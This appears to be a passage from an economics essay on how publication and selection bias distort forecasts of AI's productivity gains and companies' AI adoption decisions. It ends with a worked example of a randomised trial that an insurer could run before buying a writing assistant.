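Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) also repeats the bank's estimate that AI could automate 300 million jobs worldwide. In the 2023 report, the bank's economists reached that number by adding up parts of many jobs into full-time equivalents, so it is not a forecast of how many people will be out of work. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said in 2026 that his best guess for the unemployment rate in ten years was close to the current 4.1%.

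| Forecast | Result | Evidence for the gain | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% higher total factor productivity in ten years | Two studies of generative AI | Smaller gains on hard tasks, in a second total |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 6–7% of jobs displaced | A 15% productivity gain and past job losses | New jobs absorb displaced workers |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8% a year | Claude's estimates of time saved | None |
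| Anthropic, January 2026 | 0.6 to 1.2 points a year | The same method with more data | Failed tasks, and in the lower figures bottlenecks |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 0.7% fewer jobs in three years | Executives' expectations | None |

None of these forecasts appears to correct for missing results. Acemoglu's is easy to correct because the average gain is an input to its formula. The executives' forecast does not use published studies directly, although what executives have read may influence what they expect.

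### Tools that improve faster than the evidence

A corrected average may still be too low for a forecast that runs to the 2030s, because most of the studies behind it tested the tools of 2023 and 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Evidence on productivity also lags behind the technology. According to the report, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in one year.

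Demirer and colleagues estimated that newer coding agents roughly tripled AI's effect on software releases. There is no comparable evidence for most office work, so tripling the gains on other tasks is an assumption. If those gains did triple, PEESE's 16.7% would become 50%, and Acemoglu's calculation would give 1.3%, nearly twice his original 0.71%. PET's 7.4% would become 22% and give 0.58%, still below the original. Under PET's correction, gains would have to grow by a factor of 3.6 to match Acemoglu's original figure.

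Better tools would probably also raise the share of tasks affected. If gains reached 50% and AI were cost-effective for all of the 19.9% of tasks it could do, the ten-year gain would be 5.7%. That is about 30 times the lowest figure in the sensitivity table, and publication bias accounts for only a small part of the difference.

The formula leaves out some effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu omits the most important ways AI could affect growth, and that one of them, faster research and development, could double productivity growth. Anthropic's estimates also leave out faster innovation. Trials of individual tasks provide little evidence about this effect, so correcting their average for missing results would not make a forecast of it more reliable.

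## Decide on deployment when the evidence is selected

Unlike a forecaster, who can publish a range, a manager who is offered an AI tool has to decide whether to buy it. Most of what the manager knows about such tools comes from companies that bought them, and this evidence can make a poor project look worthwhile even if nobody hides a failure.

### How a record of past projects misleads

The economist Philippe Jehiel worked out why in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (2018), which models investors who judge a new project by looking up earlier ones that gave them the same impression. His example works as follows, with invented numbers.

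An AI project costs 60 and pays either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Each company forms its own impression beforehand, and these impressions can differ because companies notice different things. If the project will pay, it looks good to half of all companies. If it will fail, it looks bad to half. In either case, the rest find it middling.

1. Careful companies know these odds. They go ahead only with projects that look good, because a middling one is worth 50 on average and costs 60.
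2. A newcomer doesn't know the odds. Its own project looks middling, so it looks up earlier projects that also look middling to it.
3. Careful companies ran all of those projects and went ahead only when they were sure, so every one succeeded.
4. The newcomer concludes that middling projects always pay. It goes ahead and loses 10 on average.

If newcomers make up the whole market, some failures enter the record and the illusion shrinks, but not by enough.

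| Projects in the record | Share of middling projects that paid | Apparent value | Decision at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, including rejected ones | 50% | 50 | Reject |
| Those that newcomers chose | 67% | 67 | Go ahead |
| Those that careful companies chose | 100% | 100 | Go ahead |

A careful company earns 10 on average for each project it considers, and a newcomer earns 5.

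The better the other investors are at choosing, the more their record misleads a newcomer. Jehiel also found that the bias disappears if all investors form the same impression of a project, because nobody would then have invested in a middling one. If better impressions don't reliably go with better returns, investors can even invest too little.

In Jehiel's model, investors see every project that went ahead, including the failures. Readers of AI case studies seldom see the failures, and Jehiel expects that kind of survivorship bias to add to the over-optimism.

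### Experiments on missing data

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested the model on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Investing cost €1 in the later rounds, and a success paid €3.40. Participants saw one die before deciding whether to invest and could consult a record of other people's projects. The researchers told everyone the rule, so nobody needed the record. The most profitable strategy was to invest only after seeing a 9 or a 10, which has a 20% chance of coming up.

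Participants who could see the results of all projects, including those that others had turned down, invested 28% of the time in the last five rounds. Those who saw only the projects that others had chosen invested 36% of the time. The figure rose to 42% when a computer that knew all three dice replaced one person in each group of three. It was 29% when everyone in a group saw the same die. These results match the model's predictions, although people invested too often even with a complete record.

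People may make this mistake because they never think about the missing data. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess, and they knew this. Suppose someone who guessed "above" has seen 130, 110, 130 and 150. The visible average is 130, but each of the two hidden numbers must be below 100 and is 70 on average, so the best estimate is 110.

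Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. A one-line reminder of the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. A manager could easily do the same by asking in every purchasing meeting which projects the evidence leaves out.

Unlike the participants, managers don't know the true odds, which could make their errors larger. When Barron and colleagues withheld the rule, people invested even more. But managers have more time, more money at stake and colleagues who may object.

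### What companies say and what they spend

The closest thing to causal evidence about AI is a result by Menkhoff (2025), cited in a footnote of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Information about AI's potential to raise productivity changed companies' beliefs and led more of them to adopt it. This suggests that favourable evidence can cause adoption, but it leaves open how much of the effect depends on unfavourable results being missing.

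Executives supply much of that favourable information. *AI and Productivity* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, analyses about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. AI's share of the sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the AI sentences concerned future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences, so a competitor who listens to these calls hears mostly forecasts about AI.

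Companies that speak well of AI also invest more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, quotes Aakash Kalyani, one of the economists, saying that this link was absent when the team first looked in 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) puts the difference in investment growth at about 25 percentage points in the first three quarters of 2025. This is only a correlation. Most of the extra investment came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres partly to sell computing power to other AI users, so they have reason both to invest and to praise AI.

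### Investing for fear of falling behind

Some researchers have surveyed chief executives directly about their motives. In BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), 26% of British and 23% of American chief executives said they felt pressured to act on AI or risk falling behind, compared with 3% of Indian ones. In a survey reported by APMdigest, 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the value. That question was not limited to AI. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% feared their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little.

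These answers are better evidence of motive than a correlation would be, but they don't show where the fear comes from. It could come from a competitor's success story, a worried board or the executives' own experience with the tools. BCG sells advice on AI and Cisco sells the equipment that carries AI data, so both gain if readers feel behind.

The surveys may also miss the people Jehiel describes. His investors aren't afraid, because they believe the project will pay off. They would be counted among the 52% of American chief executives who told BCG they were confident in AI, together with those whose confidence is justified.

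### Usage targets and leaderboards

Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Some employees ranked themselves on Kirorank, an internal leaderboard of activity on the company's AI coding platform. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some of them gave AI agents unnecessary work to climb the ranking, and Amazon paid for the computing. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026 and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

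The leaderboard probably caused the pointless use, since the reports describe employees running agents to raise their rank. Nothing in the reports indicates that selected evidence led Amazon to set its target. But targets like this can create misleading evidence, because outsiders may take high usage as a sign that the tool works.

In an October 2026 memo to its engineers, Amazon called counts of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures, but said they had correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation could arise because AI helps or because the best teams adopted it first. More usefully, Amazon told engineers that if AI does not help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and they should document why (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). A company that collected such notes would have a record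 of its own null results.

### Job cuts on expected gains

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a survey of 1,006 executives around the world. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made small or moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people.

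This is the most direct evidence that expectations drive decisions, because the executives gave anticipation as their reason. But an executive who needs to cut costs may credit AI rather than admit to weak sales. The figures are also hard to reconcile with other surveys. Over 90% of the executives who responded to Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment so far, and half of the companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey said AI would not replace any roles.

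Klarna cut too many jobs and rehired people after its chief executive admitted to lower quality. Two larger studies suggest that other companies have been disappointed too. Angelo (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which 80% reported workforce reductions. The reductions did not correlate with higher returns. In Fortune (2026), a researcher who studied millions of employee reviews argues that layoffs in the name of AI sour staff on the technology and offset the expected gains. Both findings are correlational. Companies in trouble are more likely to cut jobs, and their returns and morale might have been poor anyway.

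### How adoption weakens the evidence

Selected evidence can lead companies to adopt AI in a way that makes later evidence worse. Suppose one AI project in 50 becomes a published success story. When companies run 1,000 projects, readers see 20 stories. When they run 10,000, readers see 200, although the rate is the same. People who judge by the number of stories will think the case for AI has grown stronger, and some will start projects of their own.

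Comparison groups shrink at the same time. Some developers already refuse to work without AI, and the companies that don't use it are increasingly unusual. More of the people labelled as non-users also use AI, which lowers the measured gain. If the true gain is 6% and 95% of the labelled users really use AI, the measured gain falls from 5.1% to 1.5% as use among the labelled non-users rises from 10% to 70%. Wide adoption can therefore make success stories more common while formal studies measure smaller and smaller gains.

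Jehiel's model includes a check on this process. As newcomers adopt, they add failures to the record, which lowers the apparent success rate of middling projects from 100% to 67%. If projects cost 70 instead of 60, that drop would deter some newcomers. This check works only if other companies can see the failures. Otherwise, the apparent success rate stays at 100% however many companies have lost money.

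Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop for AI. Each step is plausible, but the typical company has not rushed into AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or $258 per employee, while the median small company expected to spend $12,500. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, which covers businesses in and around Missouri, 34% said only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

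### The cost of too much caution

Selection can also make people too pessimistic. In Enke's experiment, participants whose first number was low saw mostly low numbers after that and guessed too low. A manager who first reads that 95% of AI pilots fail, and then notices every report of a failed project, could make the same mistake and reject a useful tool. Old evidence adds to the risk because the tools keep improving.

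There is little sign that such headlines have held back companies already investing. BCG's survey appeared months after the 95% claim, and only 6% of respondents planned to pull back if their AI investments did not pay off within 12 months. Companies that have not invested may be more affected. They told Baslandze and colleagues that their main reasons for not investing included the technology's immaturity and uncertainty about its capabilities. Some may be right, while others may be relying on what they read a year or two ago.

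A company can also give up too early. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes a J-curve in profitability, a fall followed by a rise, among companies that had built AI deeply into their processes. A manager who judged such a project during the fall might cancel it before profitability recovered. But the study also found little effect on productivity, and a fall in profitability alone is no reason to expect a recovery.

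### A trial for companies and agencies

An organisation can best avoid both errors by producing its own evidence. It can do this in five steps while it introduces the tool.

1. Write down the main measure, the lowest gain that would justify the cost, the length of the trial and the method of analysis before anyone gets the tool. A public agency can register this plan. The measure should be finished work of acceptable quality, not tokens or the share of staff who log in.
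2. Draw lots for who gets the tool first, and give it to the others later if it works. This is easiest before staff have the tool. If colleagues are likely to share the tool, draw lots between teams instead of individuals, which takes more people for the same precision.
3. Report the result for every site and every person in their original group, including those who never used the tool and sites that dropped out. Barron and colleagues' participants came closest to the best strategy when they could see every project or when everyone in a group had seen the same die.
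4. Add up the licences, training, usage charges and time spent checking the output. Usage charges can get out of hand. Osmonbekov cites a report by Axios that one company accidentally spent $500 million on the AI model Claude in a month because it had not limited its employees' use.
5. Decide in advance which results will lead to buying the tool, stopping or extending the trial, and don't stop at the first good month. If a tool does nothing, testing for significance after each of three months, instead of once, raises the chance of a false result from 5% to about 11%.

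### A claim of 25% and a break-even of 10%

Suppose the insurer has 200 clerks who each spend half their time writing letters, which costs $30,000 a year per clerk. A vendor claims that its assistant cuts writing time by 25%. After allowing for the vendor's choice of customers and tasks, the insurer expects a cut of 8%.

For each clerk, the insurer would pay $1,000 a year for the licence and $800 for training and support. Each clerk would also spend 32 hours a year checking drafts, at a cost of $1,200. The total is $3,000, so the assistant has to save 10% of writing time to pay for itself.

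| True saving in writing time | Value per clerk | Gain or loss for 200 clerks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the vendor's claim | $7,500 | +$900,000 |
| 10%, the break-even | $3,000 | $0 |
| 8%, the corrected expectation | $2,400 | −$120,000 |
| 0% | $0 | −$600,000 |

The insurer should not buy the assistant for everyone on this evidence, but it should not reject it outright either. The 8% is an average of the possible savings. If true savings in projects like this one vary around 8% with a standard deviation of 10 points, there is a 42% chance that the assistant saves more than 10%.

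So the insurer randomly picks 100 clerks across its four offices, drawing lots within each office, to use the assistant for three months while the other 100 wait. If the standard deviation of writing times across clerks is 25% of the average, and the insurer adjusts for how fast each clerk was before the trial, the standard error of the estimated saving is about 2.5 percentage points. If the saving is 8%, as expected, the insurer loses about $15,000 on the assistant during the trial, plus the cost of measuring. Being able to buy only if the measured saving is above 10% is worth about $175,000 for each year of use, averaged over all the savings the insurer thinks possible.

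If the vendor is right, waiting also costs money. Keeping 100 clerks without the assistant for three months would cost $112,500, and waiting two years for independent studies would cost $1.8 million.

The insurer sets its rule before the trial. It will buy the assistant if the measured saving is above 15% and stop if it is below 5%, because the 95% interval is then entirely above or below the break-even. If the saving is between 5% and 15%, it will continue the trial for three more months, which also gives clerks time to learn, and then buy only if the saving is above 10%. It doesn't need to correct the measured saving for publication bias, because it will see the result whatever it is.

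The trial report should include all four offices, because the best result alone would probably overstate the saving. With 50 clerks in each office, an office's result has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true saving is 8% everywhere, the best of the four offices will show about 13% on average. A manager who saw only that result would buy the assistant for everyone and lose $120,000 a year, and the vendor could publish the result as a success story. If one office does much better than the others, the insurer should run a second trial there before buying the assistant for that office.
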